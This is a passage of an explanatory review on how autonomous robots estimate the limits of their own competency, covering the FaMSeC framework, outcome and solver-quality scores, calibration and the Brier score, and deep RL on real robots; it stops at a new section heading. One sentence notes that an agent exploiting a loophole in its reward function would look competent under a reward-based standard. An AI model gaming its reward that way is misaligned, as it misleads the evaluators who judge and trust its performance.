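# How autonomous robots assess the limits of their own competency, and how far deep reinforcement learning has come

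## What it means for a robot to know the limits of its competency

Competency self-assessment is an autonomous robot's estimate of how well it can do a given task under given conditions. The robot may make this estimate before, during or after the task, and it can report the estimate to a person or act on it, for example by declining the task. Some researchers prefer the term "proficiency self-assessment", which *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) defines as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can do a task in a particular context.

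The subject grew out of the practical problem of deciding which tasks to delegate to a robot. People are fairly good at guessing what another person can do. After watching a colleague drive a van through town, for example, they have a reasonable idea of how that colleague would manage on a mountain road. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that this skill does not carry over to robots, which often succeed and fail in ways that no human would, and that robots generally cannot report where their abilities end. Users may then give a robot tasks it cannot do, or leave it idle when it could have done the job.

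Suppose a dispatcher asks a delivery robot to cross a district where it has never driven and arrive within ten minutes. To accept or decline on good grounds, the robot needs to estimate its chance of arriving in time with the cargo intact. That estimate depends on whether its map and traffic model fit the new district, and whether its route planner has enough computing time for a road network of that size. It also depends on whether the dispatcher wants the robot to meet the time limit no matter what, or only if it can also keep off the pavement. Past trips through similar districts would help. Even if the robot and its plan are sound, the district may be hard to cross, for example because there is a drawbridge in the middle, and the robot will still be late on some days. Israelsen and colleagues build five separate confidence factors out of questions like these.

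### Agents, policies and rewards

Their running example is a version of the same case, in which an autonomous truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal them. Roadside sensors give some information about where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the truck's software, can approve the run or cancel it before it starts.

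The *agent* in this problem is the software, meaning the algorithms, models and data that make the truck's decisions. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks the next action from what it observes. A common mathematical frame for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

- states, here the positions of the truck and the gang;
- actions, such as going straight, turning or staying put;
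- transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- rewards, a number for each step.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

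V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn a policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), neural networks represent the policy, the value estimates or a model of the world.

The value function is an inadequate measure of competency because it averages over possible futures and so hides the spread of outcomes, which the dispatcher needs to know. Israelsen and colleagues give the truck −100 for each step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches it and +1000 on arrival, numbers that they chose only for illustration. With γ set to 0.9, a bold route with four steps on the road has a total discounted reward of about 312 if the truck then arrives, and −1000 if the gang catches it instead. If the truck gets through four times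 in five, the value of the route is about 50. A cautious route with six steps on the road and a certain arrival has a value of about 63. The two values are close, yet the bakery loses one load in five on the bold route and none on the cautious one.

### The parts of an assessment

Israelsen and colleagues separate six things that everyday talk about a "good robot" runs together.

| Part | Meaning | In the delivery case |
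|---|---|---|
| Agent | The algorithms, models and data that choose the actions | The planning software on the truck |
| Context | The hardware, the surroundings, the constraints and the starting conditions | The truck and its processor, the road network, the weather |
| Outcome | Any result of the run that someone wants to measure | Minutes to delivery, captures by the gang, damaged doughnuts |
| Evaluator | The person or program that judges the agent, possibly the agent itself | The dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a monitoring program |
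| Standard | The benchmark for an acceptable outcome | Arrival within ten minutes |
| Indicator | A function that compares outcomes with the standard | The share of simulated runs that meet the ten minutes |

Applying an indicator produces a competency statement. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) gives an example for an aircraft that has to fly to a target: "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes." A statement can also specify an operating range. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, as long as the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C.

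Hardware counts as context in this scheme because the same software can run on many vehicles, and a planner that works well on one truck may fail on another whose processor overheats. Outcomes can include how the truck makes the delivery as well as whether it succeeds, such as whether it stayed at least four intersections away from the gang or was courteous to other drivers.

An outside evaluator sets the standard, so the agent cannot lower it to suit itself, but this protection is only partial. Israelsen and colleagues point out that if the evaluator defines the standard purely in terms of reward, an agent that exploits a loophole in the reward function will also look competent.

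An assessment before the run helps the dispatcher decide whether to send the truck. During the run, news of a closed road may make a new one necessary. Afterwards, an assessment can show whether the truck needs better software or hardware. Before departure, the robot has to rely mostly on simulated runs, but once it is under way it can compare its actual record with its model's predictions. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) uses a search-and-rescue robot to show how falling debris or an unexpected obstacle can quickly make the early forecast outdated. The robot could repeat the full forecast at regular intervals, but this wastes computation when nothing has changed and is too computationally demanding for some kinds of agent.

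### Capability, explanation and guarantee

Competency is easily confused with three related ideas, one of which is raw capability. A truck's top speed, payload and sensor range stay the same from task to task, but its competency depends on the task, the context and the standard it must meet. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can deliver bread or medical supplies about as well, because the change of cargo does not make the task harder. If the owner later requires the truck to use as little fuel as possible, or never exceed the speed limit, its competency may drop even though no part of it has changed, because its designers had not planned for those demands.

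Competency assessment also differs from explainable AI. Researchers in explainable AI try to make an agent's decisions understandable, for example by giving a reason for each action, and their methods usually assume that the agent can do the task. Competency assessment takes the decision process as given and estimates whether it is good enough for the task. A truck could give a clear reason for every turn on a run it had almost no chance of finishing. The two fields do overlap. For example, some explanation methods identify critical states, where a poor action has the worst consequences for the agent, and a designer can treat these as likely bottlenecks. But these methods rely on the agent's own rewards and policy, so errors in either affect which states they identify.

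A safety guarantee is stronger than a competency statement. Engineers who use formal methods write the task in a logical language, such as linear temporal logic, and can then prove whether an agent will meet the specification. In a deterministic setting, the answer is yes or no. But the computation required grows quickly with the size of the problem, and randomness makes the problem harder, so engineers often have to settle for conservative approximations and a bound on the probability of failure. A competency estimate is easier to obtain but comes without a proof. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks formal guarantees and regard the two approaches as complementary.

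### Chance and ignorance

A robot can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. The first, *aleatoric* uncertainty, comes from chance or from variables that the robot cannot observe. In several of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, the truck reaches its chosen intersection with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up at another neighbouring intersection. A thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of that probability, but they would not help the truck predict where its next turn will lead.

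*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Suppose a low railway bridge stands in the district that the delivery robot has never entered. The robot either fits under the bridge or does not, and it lacks only the measurement, which it could get in a single trip.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different remedies. New data can reduce epistemic uncertainty if it covers what the model lacks, such as a measurement of the bridge, but more trips through familiar districts would not help. Until someone collects the missing data, the robot has good reason to decline the task or go slowly. The options for aleatoric uncertainty are to take a different route, loosen the standard or accept the risk. A new sensor sometimes helps too, because some of what looks like chance is only hidden from view, like the gang's position.

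A single probability may not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. One robot may report a 60% chance of arriving on time because it has driven the route a thousand times and been on time for six hundred of those trips. Another may report 60% because a neural network produced that figure for a district unlike any in its training data. The supervisor sees the same number from both robots, but only the first robot's estimate deserves much weight.

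### Calibration and the Brier score

A competency statement is a prediction, so an evaluator can check it against results. The usual test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated robot succeeds in about 80% of the runs for which it states an 80% chance of success. A single run cannot show whether a robot is well calibrated, because a robot that states 80% and then fails may have been right about its chances.

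A *reliability diagram* shows calibration over many runs. The evaluator groups the runs by the probability of success that the robot stated beforehand, then plots the share of successes in each group against that probability. If the robot is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If the robot stated 80% before fifty runs and thirty of them succeeded, the point lies at 0.8 across and 0.6 up, below the diagonal, which means the robot is overconfident. A point above the diagonal means the robot is underconfident, so the dispatcher will cancel runs that would have gone well.

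The *Brier score* condenses the record into one number, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of success that the robot stated for run i, and oᵢ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A robot that states 0.8 scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails. A robot that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for an uninformative forecast.

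The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating its true belief. If the real chance of success is q and the robot states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The robot controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If the real chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, overstating it as 1.0 gives 0.20, and understating it as 0.5 gives 0.25.

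Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A robot that succeeds on half of its runs and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help a dispatcher decide which runs to cancel. Suppose a second robot has the same overall success rate but states 90% before half of its runs and 10% before the rest, and both figures are accurate. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first robot, because its forecasts distinguish runs that are likely to succeed from those that are likely to fail.

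Israelsen and colleagues stress that the Brier score measures the quality of the robot's self-assessment, not of its driving. A robot that fails every time and always reports a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score of zero. The score also depends on how hard the tasks are. If 95% of runs succeed, a robot that always reports a 95% chance of success scores 0.0475 without distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Brier scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without the success rates.

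### Methods, and a comparison with people

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts existing methods by the type of algorithm they use. *Test-based* methods use statistical measures, such as the distance between two probability distributions, to compare an agent's predicted or observed behaviour with a reference. *Learning-based* methods learn to estimate competency from data, for example by training a classifier on good and bad runs. *Knowledge-based* methods reason from explicit facts and rules about the task and the robot. In practice, these categories overlap. A system can learn a simulator from data and then test the simulated runs against a standard, roughly as Acharya and colleagues did in 2022.

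A second survey of the same year, *Competence Awareness for Humans and Machines* (2024), compares the machine methods with the psychology of competence. It concludes that current algorithms do not yet match the range or complexity of human competence awareness. It also discusses competence motivation, roughly the drive to become good at something, which most of the robotics work leaves out. A robot with an estimate of its own weak points could in principle use it to choose what to practise, as well as to warn a supervisor.

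People are an imperfect model to copy, though. According to *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, poor performers give wrong answers and also lack the expertise to notice that they are wrong. Israelsen and colleagues see a parallel risk in machines. A robot that forecasts its success by simulation relies largely on its own model of the task. If the model leaves out the railway bridge, both the plan and the robot's confidence in it will be wrong, and a check inside the model will not reveal the error. They therefore want objective measures such as the Brier score, which take actual outcomes into account.

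### The state of the field in 2022, and deep RL on real robots

Acharya and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the design of competency-aware agents was "fairly nascent", especially in deep RL and autonomous robotics. They named three earlier lines of work, none of which used deep learning. One assessed the bounds of competency for unmanned vehicles, another estimated a robot's confidence in performing a given task, and the third used human feedback to build up a model of the agent's competency over time. They also found research on explainability in deep RL, but most of it analysed models and policies to explain behaviour that people had already seen, whereas they wanted a forecast before deployment.

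The short list of predecessors supports the claim that the field is young, even though researchers introducing their own method have some reason to make it. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues still described self-assessment as an emerging field, with its research dispersed across artificial intelligence, robotics and human factors. Their opinion is not quite independent, because Nisar Ahmed of the University of Colorado Boulder is an author of both papers and of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from his circle. The survey on humans and machines, which had Australian funding, gives outside support by describing machine learning researchers as only beginning to understand the need for such self-assessment.

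Deep RL had by then moved some way out of the laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) rate its uses by real-world success, from level 0 (tested only in simulation) through laboratory and field trials to level 5 (used in a commercial product). Deep RL policies have raced drones at champion level, and they help control the gait of four-legged robots from companies such as ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics. In urban driving, Tang and colleagues found deep RL still limited to simulation or strictly confined cases. Object handling falls in between. Deep RL does well there when engineers can specify a detailed reward in advance, but less well on more varied tasks such as picking up and placing objects. The ratings are approximate because many of the papers behind them describe a single real-world trial.

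Engineers build most of the more mature systems by training the policy in a simulator and then running it on the physical robot with no further training. This works best for walking and navigation, where the physics is comparatively easy to simulate. But the robot first encounters real conditions during deployment, and any gap between the simulator and the real world adds to its epistemic uncertainty. Tang and colleagues' scale measures how widely researchers have shown that a policy works in real use, not whether the robot can estimate its own chance of success. A walking robot at level 5 may therefore have no competency self-assessment.

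## Confidence set by hand, then computed from the robot's own planner (2015–2019)

*Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes, 2015) introduced the term "machine self-confidence" and proposed a graphical display that shows the operator of an unmanned vehicle where the vehicle's competency ends. During a task, the display warns the operator about gaps in the vehicle's perception and decision-making. People set the confidence values behind these warnings. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), experts have to assign the values in advance for every scenario the vehicle could meet.

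Experts can draw on knowledge that isn't in the vehicle's software, such as long experience of how a certain sensor behaves in fog. But they have to supply a value for every combination of conditions. Ten road networks, five kinds of weather and four sensor conditions require 200 values, none of which covers an eleventh network.

Another group had a robot compute its own confidence that year, though only for identifying parts in bin-picking. In this task, a robot arm has to take a particular part out of a bin of jumbled parts, so its software must first recognise the part and estimate its position and orientation. Israelsen and colleagues describe the confidence estimate in *Toward Estimating Task Execution Confidence for Robotic Bin-Picking Applications* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and Gupta, 2015) as a goodness-of-fit measure for the visual identification of objects. It is based on residuals,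 the differences between what a model predicts and what the sensors record. Large residuals suggest that the software has the wrong part or has misjudged its position or orientation.

The group soon put a confidence measure to practical use in *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, 2016). The robot checks the quality of its part recognition, then either picks the part or calls a remote human operator to resolve the problem. The group tested the system on a two-armed Baxter robot. The reason for calling an operator is largely economic. In Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help*, the head of the group argues that human help before a failure usually costs far less than recovering from a system shutdown.

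This approach does not require anyone to enter a confidence value for each bin. But someone still has to choose how poor a match must be before the robot should stop and call for help, or supply the costs needed to calculate that threshold. The measure also covers only perception, so a robot may recognise a part perfectly and still have a bad plan for getting it out.

A third paper from 2015, by Kuter and Miller, presents a method that searches for events that could make a given plan fail, then checks whether the robot could repair the plan if they happened. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) object in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* that this method relies on a fixed store of knowledge about the task, and so works only in well-understood surroundings.

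### Five factors from one planner

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) was an attempt to replace the experts' table of values with a calculation. Aitken, Ahmed and three colleagues began it with a 2016 workshop paper that proposed five factors and a way to compute one of them. A 2018 paper added a way to compute a second. The full account, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, followed in 2024, and Israelsen and colleagues published the journal version in December 2025.

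The method uses information that a planner already produces. To plan a route, the delivery truck's software needs a model of the roads and the gang, a set of rewards, and an algorithm that turns these into a policy. It can then simulate the policy many times and examine the results. FaMSeC assigns a separate confidence factor to each stage.

| Factor | Question it answers | Example of a change that should move it |
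|---|---|---|
| User intent | Did the system translate the dispatcher's wishes into the right task and rewards? | An ambiguous instruction lowers it |
| Model validity | Are the models and data close enough to the real world? | A model with finer steps in time and space raises it |
| Solver quality | Are the planner's approximations good enough for this task? | More simulated samples per decision raise it |
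| Expected outcome | How favourable is the whole range of results that the policy can produce? | A compulsory stop far from the destination lowers it |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs, by this truck or others, suggest? | Poor results on the same road network lower it |

The examples come from hypothetical cases in which Israelsen and colleagues describe how each factor should behave. The factors also affect one another. A more detailed model may describe the roads better, but it also gives the planner more to compute, so solver quality can fall unless the truck gets more computing time.

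An analogy in the 2018 paper distinguishes solver quality from expected outcome, the two factors that are easiest to confuse. A gifted athlete may be so far behind in a match that winning is nearly impossible, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low expected outcome. A poor athlete may be too naive to judge the state of the match, which corresponds to low solver quality and makes the athlete's forecast of the outcome unreliable.

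### Why the value function is not enough

A planner for a Markov decision process already assigns a value V(s) to every state, but this value is an average and hides the risk of losing the load, as the earlier comparison of a bold and a cautious route showed. Israelsen and colleagues give further reasons not to call the truck competent just because V(s) reaches some minimum in every state.

One is the work of setting the minimum. Each state in the delivery problem combines the truck's position with the gang's, so a network of 45 intersections has 45 × 45 = 2,025 states. A designer who wants a minimum for each of the five possible actions in each state has to set 10,125 numbers, many of them for situations the truck will never encounter.

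A deeper problem is that the size of a value has no fixed meaning. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, all the values grow tenfold but their order stays the same, so the truck drives exactly as before. In the earlier example, the bold route's value would rise from about 50 to about 500, and the cautious route's from about 63 to about 630. A standard of "at least 100" would reject both routes before the change and accept both after it.

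A designer could try to avoid this by stating all rewards in dollars, which would give the numbers a meaning at first. But in practice designers adjust rewards until the robot's behaviour looks right, and the adjusted figures may no longer match the bakery's accounts. Even a perfectly accurate dollar value would be an average over possible outcomes.

Israelsen and colleagues therefore separate the function that the planner maximises from the one that an evaluator uses to judge the result. They call the second function a *meta-utility*. The evaluator applies it after the policy already exists, so the meta-utility can reflect what the evaluator cares about without having to be convenient for planning.

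One candidate was cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain results. In this theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and give too much weight to extreme outcomes. The theory would suit a report for human readers, but its functions are hard to determine for each user. FaMSeC instead uses a simpler ratio from financial portfolio analysis.

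### The outcome score

Let z be the outcome of a run, with higher values better, and let z* be the lowest outcome that the evaluator will accept. The *upper partial moment* (UPM) is the expected gain above the standard, counting a run that falls short as zero. The *lower partial moment* (LPM) is the expected shortfall below it, counting a run that meets the standard as zero:

UPM = E[max(z − z*, 0)]

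LPM = E[max(z* − z, 0)]

The ratio r = UPM/LPM is 1 when gains and shortfalls balance. It falls to 0 if the robot never exceeds the standard and grows without limit as the shortfalls vanish. A number with no upper limit is awkward to report to a dispatcher, so Israelsen and colleagues map it onto a scale from −1 to 1 with a logistic function of log r. With the steepness set to 1, the function reduces to (r − 1)/(r + 1). Multiplying top and bottom by LPM gives

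outcome score = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM).

Suppose a run yields +25 or −5 with equal probability. If z* = 0, the UPM is half of 25, or 12.5, and the LPM is half of 5, or 2.5. The score is 10/15 = 2/3, which indicates fairly high confidence. If the evaluator raises z* to 10 while the robot and its behaviour stay the same, the good result exceeds the standard by 15 and the bad result misses it by 15. Both moments are then 7.5 and the score is 0. At z* = 20 the score drops to −2/3.

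The formula has a second reading. UPM − LPM is the average outcome minus the standard, and UPM + LPM is the average distance from the standard in either direction, so

outcome score = (E[z] − z*)/E|z − z*|.

The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the average outcome is above or below the standard, and the spread of outcomes affects how far the score is from zero. The outcome score still depends partly on the average, but it corrects the problem with rescaling. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and the evaluator does the same to z*, the score does not change. The evaluator can also choose an outcome unrelated to rewards, such as minutes to spare on arrival.

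Israelsen and colleagues say that a meta-utility should ideally rank policies in the same order as the planner's own value function. The outcome score sometimes ranks them differently. At z* = 0, a plan that is certain to earn 5 scores 1, ahead of the gamble between +25 and −5, even though the gamble earns 10 on average. The outcome score's ranking is arguably better for a dispatcher who mainly wants to know whether the truck will meet the standard.

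To apply the score to the truck, they let z be its total undiscounted reward and set z* = 0. With −100 for each step on the road and +1000 on arrival, the truck breaks even if it arrives in ten steps without meeting the gang. They computed an optimal policy by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the values of all states until they settle, and simulated it 10,000 times on one typical map. The outcomes fell into two clusters, deliveries and captures. Captures were slightly more common, and the score was below zero. Better planning could not have helped because the policy was already optimal; the map and starting positions made the task too hard for the standard they had set.

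Three further maps, each simulated 1,000 times, show the effect of the surroundings more clearly. On a map where the truck could not reach its destination without being captured, the score was −1. On a map with a few routes past the gang, the score was higher but still negative, because success depended on the gang moving the right way. On a map with several escape routes, the score was clearly positive.

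The choice of outcome can still distort the result. A truck that dodges the gang for fifteen steps and then delivers its doughnuts ends with 1000 − 1500 = −500, well below the standard. The score therefore mainly measures whether the truck can arrive quickly and gives little credit for evasion. An evaluator who cares about both could compute a score for each. A later version of the method handles ranked classes of outcomes.

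### Different risks with the same score

A single number loses some information about a range of outcomes. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive score may mean frequent small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or frequent small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. The score also doesn't always reflect scale. At z* = 0, an even chance of +1 or −1 gets the same score as an even chance of +100 or −100.

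The following three cases all have a UPM/LPM ratio of 5 at z* = 0. The last column uses a variant that counts only probabilities.

| Results in 100 runs | Score at z* = 0 | Score at z* = 10 | Probabilities only, z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25 in 50 runs, −5 in 50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 in 99 runs, −99 in 1 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.98 |
| −1 in 99 runs, +495 in 1 | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.98 |

A dispatcher would want to treat these cases very differently. In the last one, the robot misses the standard on 99 runs out of 100, yet it gets the same score as a robot that meets the standard 99 times.

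The variant divides the probability of exceeding the standard by the probability of falling short. Israelsen and colleagues call this the *Omega ratio*, though in finance that name usually means the version with margins. If p is the chance of success, the same mapping to a scale from −1 to 1 turns the ratio into 2p − 1. The variant suits tasks where only success or failure matters, and Acharya and colleagues later used it for deep RL agents. But it ignores the size of a failure, so a truck that arrives one minute late counts the same as one that never arrives.

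Varying z* recovers much of the lost information, as the third column of the table shows. An evaluator who sees the scores for a range of standards can tell the three cases apart. Israelsen and colleagues also suggest using separate thresholds for gains and losses, or squaring the margins so that large ones count for more. All of these give the supervisor more to read, but part of the score's appeal was that it is a single number.

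### Solver quality

The 2016 method for the outcome score assumes that the truck has an optimal policy. Value iteration can find one for a small problem, but it must evaluate every state and action, which becomes impractical as the problem grows. Robots therefore often use approximate methods. These experiments use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current state and uses the results to choose the next move. Its *depth* is the number of steps it looks ahead. Solver quality is meant to show how well such a method does on a given task.

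The first difficulty is choosing what to compare between two solvers. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues chose to simulate each solver's policy many times and compare the distributions of total reward. This works for any kind of solver, but the simulations take computing time. They also considered comparing the values that the solvers assign to each state, but tree search may evaluate only a small share of the states that value iteration covers. Another option was to compare the share of states covered, but a thorough solver can still produce a bad policy.

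They measure the gap between two reward distributions, P and Q, with the *Hellinger distance* H:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(P(r)Q(r)) dr

H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If both are normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, this becomes

H² = 1 − √(2σ_Pσ_Q/(σ_P² + σ_Q²)) · exp(−(μ_P − μ_Q)²/(4(σ_P² + σ_Q²))).

For two normal distributions with standard deviations of 100 and means 200 apart, H² is about 0.39 and H is about 0.63. The formula for normal distributions is convenient but fits the truck's rewards badly, because they form one cluster for deliveries and another for captures. Israelsen and colleagues admit that assuming normality can be hard to justify, and they offer a version for histograms.

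A distance alone does not show which solver is better, or whether the difference matters. Two solvers with average rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no variation have a Hellinger distance close to 1, but if rewards on other tasks run from −1000 to 1000, the difference is trivial. The method therefore adds a sign and a scale:

M = sgn(μ_C − μ_T) · √f · H, where f = |μ_C − μ_T|/(r_H − r_L)

C stands for the *candidate* solver on the truck and T for the *trusted* reference solver. r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in a set of training tasks. A logistic function then maps M to a score between 0 and 2. A score of 1 means the candidate does about as well as the reference, and lower scores mean it does worse.

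Both papers print the logistic function with M divided by 5, which is probably a misprint for multiplication. They describe a score that nears its limits at M = ±1, but at M = 1 division gives only 1.10, while multiplication gives 1.99. The later paper also prints the difference between the means the wrong way round.

If the candidate has the lower mean, multiplication gives the two distributions from the example above a score of about 0.66 when the rewards in training span 4,000 points, and about 0.20 when they span only 400. Israelsen and colleagues show the same effect in a synthetic example, where the score for one pair of distributions falls from 0.667 to 0.002 as the range shrinks from 5 to 0.05. The meaning of a solver-quality score thus depends heavily on the tasks in the training set, and one task with extreme rewards could push all candidates' scores towards 1.

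### A reference for tasks that nobody has solved

Israelsen and colleagues use a trusted solver as the reference, typically one with more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board. They don't use the optimal policy because a truck that could compute it would not need an approximation. The reference does not have to be perfect. If a candidate scores above 1, the reference is doing badly on that kind of task, which is also useful to know.

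Running the trusted solver on each new road network would defeat the purpose, so they train a *surrogate model* to predict its results. The idea comes from research on *empirical hardness models*, which predict how long an algorithm will take on a problem from features of the problem. The procedure has two stages:

1. Before deployment, engineers run the trusted solver on many training tasks and simulate its policies. The surrogate learns to predict the mean and spread of the rewards from features such as the number of intersections or the chance that the truck ends up where it intended to go.
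2. On a new task, the truck simulates its own candidate policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction for the trusted solver.

For the delivery problem, Israelsen and colleagues trained the surrogate on 341 randomly generated road networks. The surrogate used one neural network to predict the mean reward and another to predict its standard error. This planner-based method makes modest use of deep learning, since the networks predict how another solver would perform and tree search still chooses the truck's actions.

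### What the simulations found

In the first two experiments, Israelsen and colleagues left out the surrogate and simulated all the solvers directly. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked nine steps ahead. Candidates that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well, while those that looked only one to three steps ahead did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only the candidates that looked 22 and 28 steps ahead performed nearly as well. The score reflected that looking about nine steps ahead was ample for the small map but far too little for the large one.

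Oddly, on the large map, the solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than solvers with depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that moderate foresight made the truck hesitate because of the gang and lose reward by waiting, while the short-sighted truck kept driving. Looking further ahead does not always improve a policy, so a designer who set confidence by hand according to search depth would have been wrong here.

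Two more experiments used the surrogate on the small map, with a trusted solver of depth 8 as the reference. A candidate of depth 3 was slightly better than the reference when the truck had a 25% chance of moving in its chosen direction, and slightly worse when the chance was 75%. A candidate of depth 1 was moderately worse at 25% and much worse at 75%. Deeper planning probably helps more when the truck's actions have predictable effects, which would explain both results.

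The surrogate could also help at the design stage. It predicted volatile results for the trusted solver when the truck's chance of moving as intended was below 0.9. Below about 0.65, adjusting how widely the tree search explores seemed to make little difference. An engineer could conclude that trucks for such conditions need a different solver.

These experiments show that the score moves in sensible directions, but they are a mild test. Even the larger map has only 2,025 joint positions, few enough for value iteration to solve exactly, and solver quality matters most on problems too large to solve that way. The experiments also simulated the gang, the roads and the sensors, and gave the truck a correct model of them. Israelsen and colleagues did not derive all the constants. They chose the square root of f because it gave reasonable results, and in 2018 they left the search for a better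 exponent to future user studies.

### A correct warning with a misleading cause

The two scores have to be interpreted together, as one of the simulations shows. On the map with several escape routes, a policy from fully converged value iteration gave good results and a high outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues then simulated an unconverged policy on the same map, produced by stopping the solver before its values settled. Every run ended with a negative total reward, and the outcome score was −1.

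The score of −1 is a correct forecast for that policy. But a dispatcher who sees only this number could easily conclude that the route is too dangerous and cancel the run, when the planner only needs more time. A low solver-quality score beside the outcome score would show that the problem is in the planning.

The outcome score is a reliable sign of a hard task only if the policy is sound, but the solver-quality score can be accurate however likely the robot is to succeed. Both scores also depend on the model of the world, so both can be high even when the model omits something like the low railway bridge.

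For his 2019 doctoral thesis, Israelsen tested whether these reports help people. He recruited 255 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each 40 simulated delivery tasks, in which they decided whether to send the truck or cancel the run. Some participants saw a report of the expected outcome, of solver quality, or of both, in words instead of numbers, while a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a large amount for approving a run that ended in capture, and lost a small amount for cancelling.

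According to Israelsen and Ahmed, the reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores and hardly affected how long they took to decide. Trust in the truck rose only a little. Israelsen and colleagues read this as a good sign, because a large increase would have been unwarranted when the task was hard and the truck often failed. That is plausible, but a small effect on a questionnaire can have other causes.

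### The factors without a general computation

In 2022, Israelsen and Ahmed still listed metrics for model validity, user intent and past experience as ongoing work, and the full account of FaMSeC contains only ideas for them. The outcome and solver-quality scores take the task description as given and measure what the software does with it. The other three metrics have to assess the description itself, which depends on what the user meant and what the designer chose to include, and there are fewer numbers to work with.

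Model validity is the closest to being solved. If the truck keeps a log of its states, actions and rewards, an evaluator can use a statistical test to estimate how probable that log would be if the model were right. But the truck has no log before its first trip in a new district. The test is also difficult if the model is a simulator or a neural network without explicit transition probabilities. Later work used a limited version during missions, and a related approach checks design assumptions one by one.

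For user intent, Israelsen and colleagues distinguish correctness from coverage. Correctness is whether the rewards rank the possible runs as the user would, and existing methods for inferring a person's preferences from behaviour could help test this. Coverage is whether the model contains everything that matters for the task. If the dispatcher wants the truck to keep off the pavement but the model has no variable for the pavement, adjusting the rewards cannot express that preference. They know of no general technique for checking coverage. Any such technique would also have to give the same answer for the infinitely many models that describe the same task equally well.

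Past experience is hard to use because useful lessons often come from other tasks and other robots. In one example, high fuel prices lead the gang either to give up a chase after a fixed number of steps or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. Another delivery company may know this, but the truck's model cannot represent it. A general method would have to decide which past cases are similar enough to use and how much weight to give them against the model's forecast.

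The framework also lacks an established way to combine the five factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting them side by side or taking the lowest. Averaging them would be risky because it could hide a severe weakness that can ruin a run by itself. For example, a truck with an excellent planner but a map of the wrong city could get a middling score.

In FaMSeC, people no longer need to write down a confidence value for each situation, but they still have to choose the acceptable outcome, the trusted solver and the training tasks. The framework also assumes that the truck's perception is reliable, whereas the bin-picking work had measured perception.

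Its reliance on simulation is a more serious obstacle for deep RL. Both computed scores need forecasts of complete runs, which a planner can produce from an explicit model of the world. Many deep RL agents learn a policy or value function directly from experience, without such a model. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that full outcome predictions are much harder to obtain in that case.

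## Learning limits from human feedback and from broken assumptions (2020–2023)

Between 2020 and 2023, other groups looked for evidence of a robot's limits without simulating complete runs. They studied the interventions of the person in charge, the conditions that the robot's software relies on, and a person's answers about unfamiliar surroundings.

### Levels of autonomy

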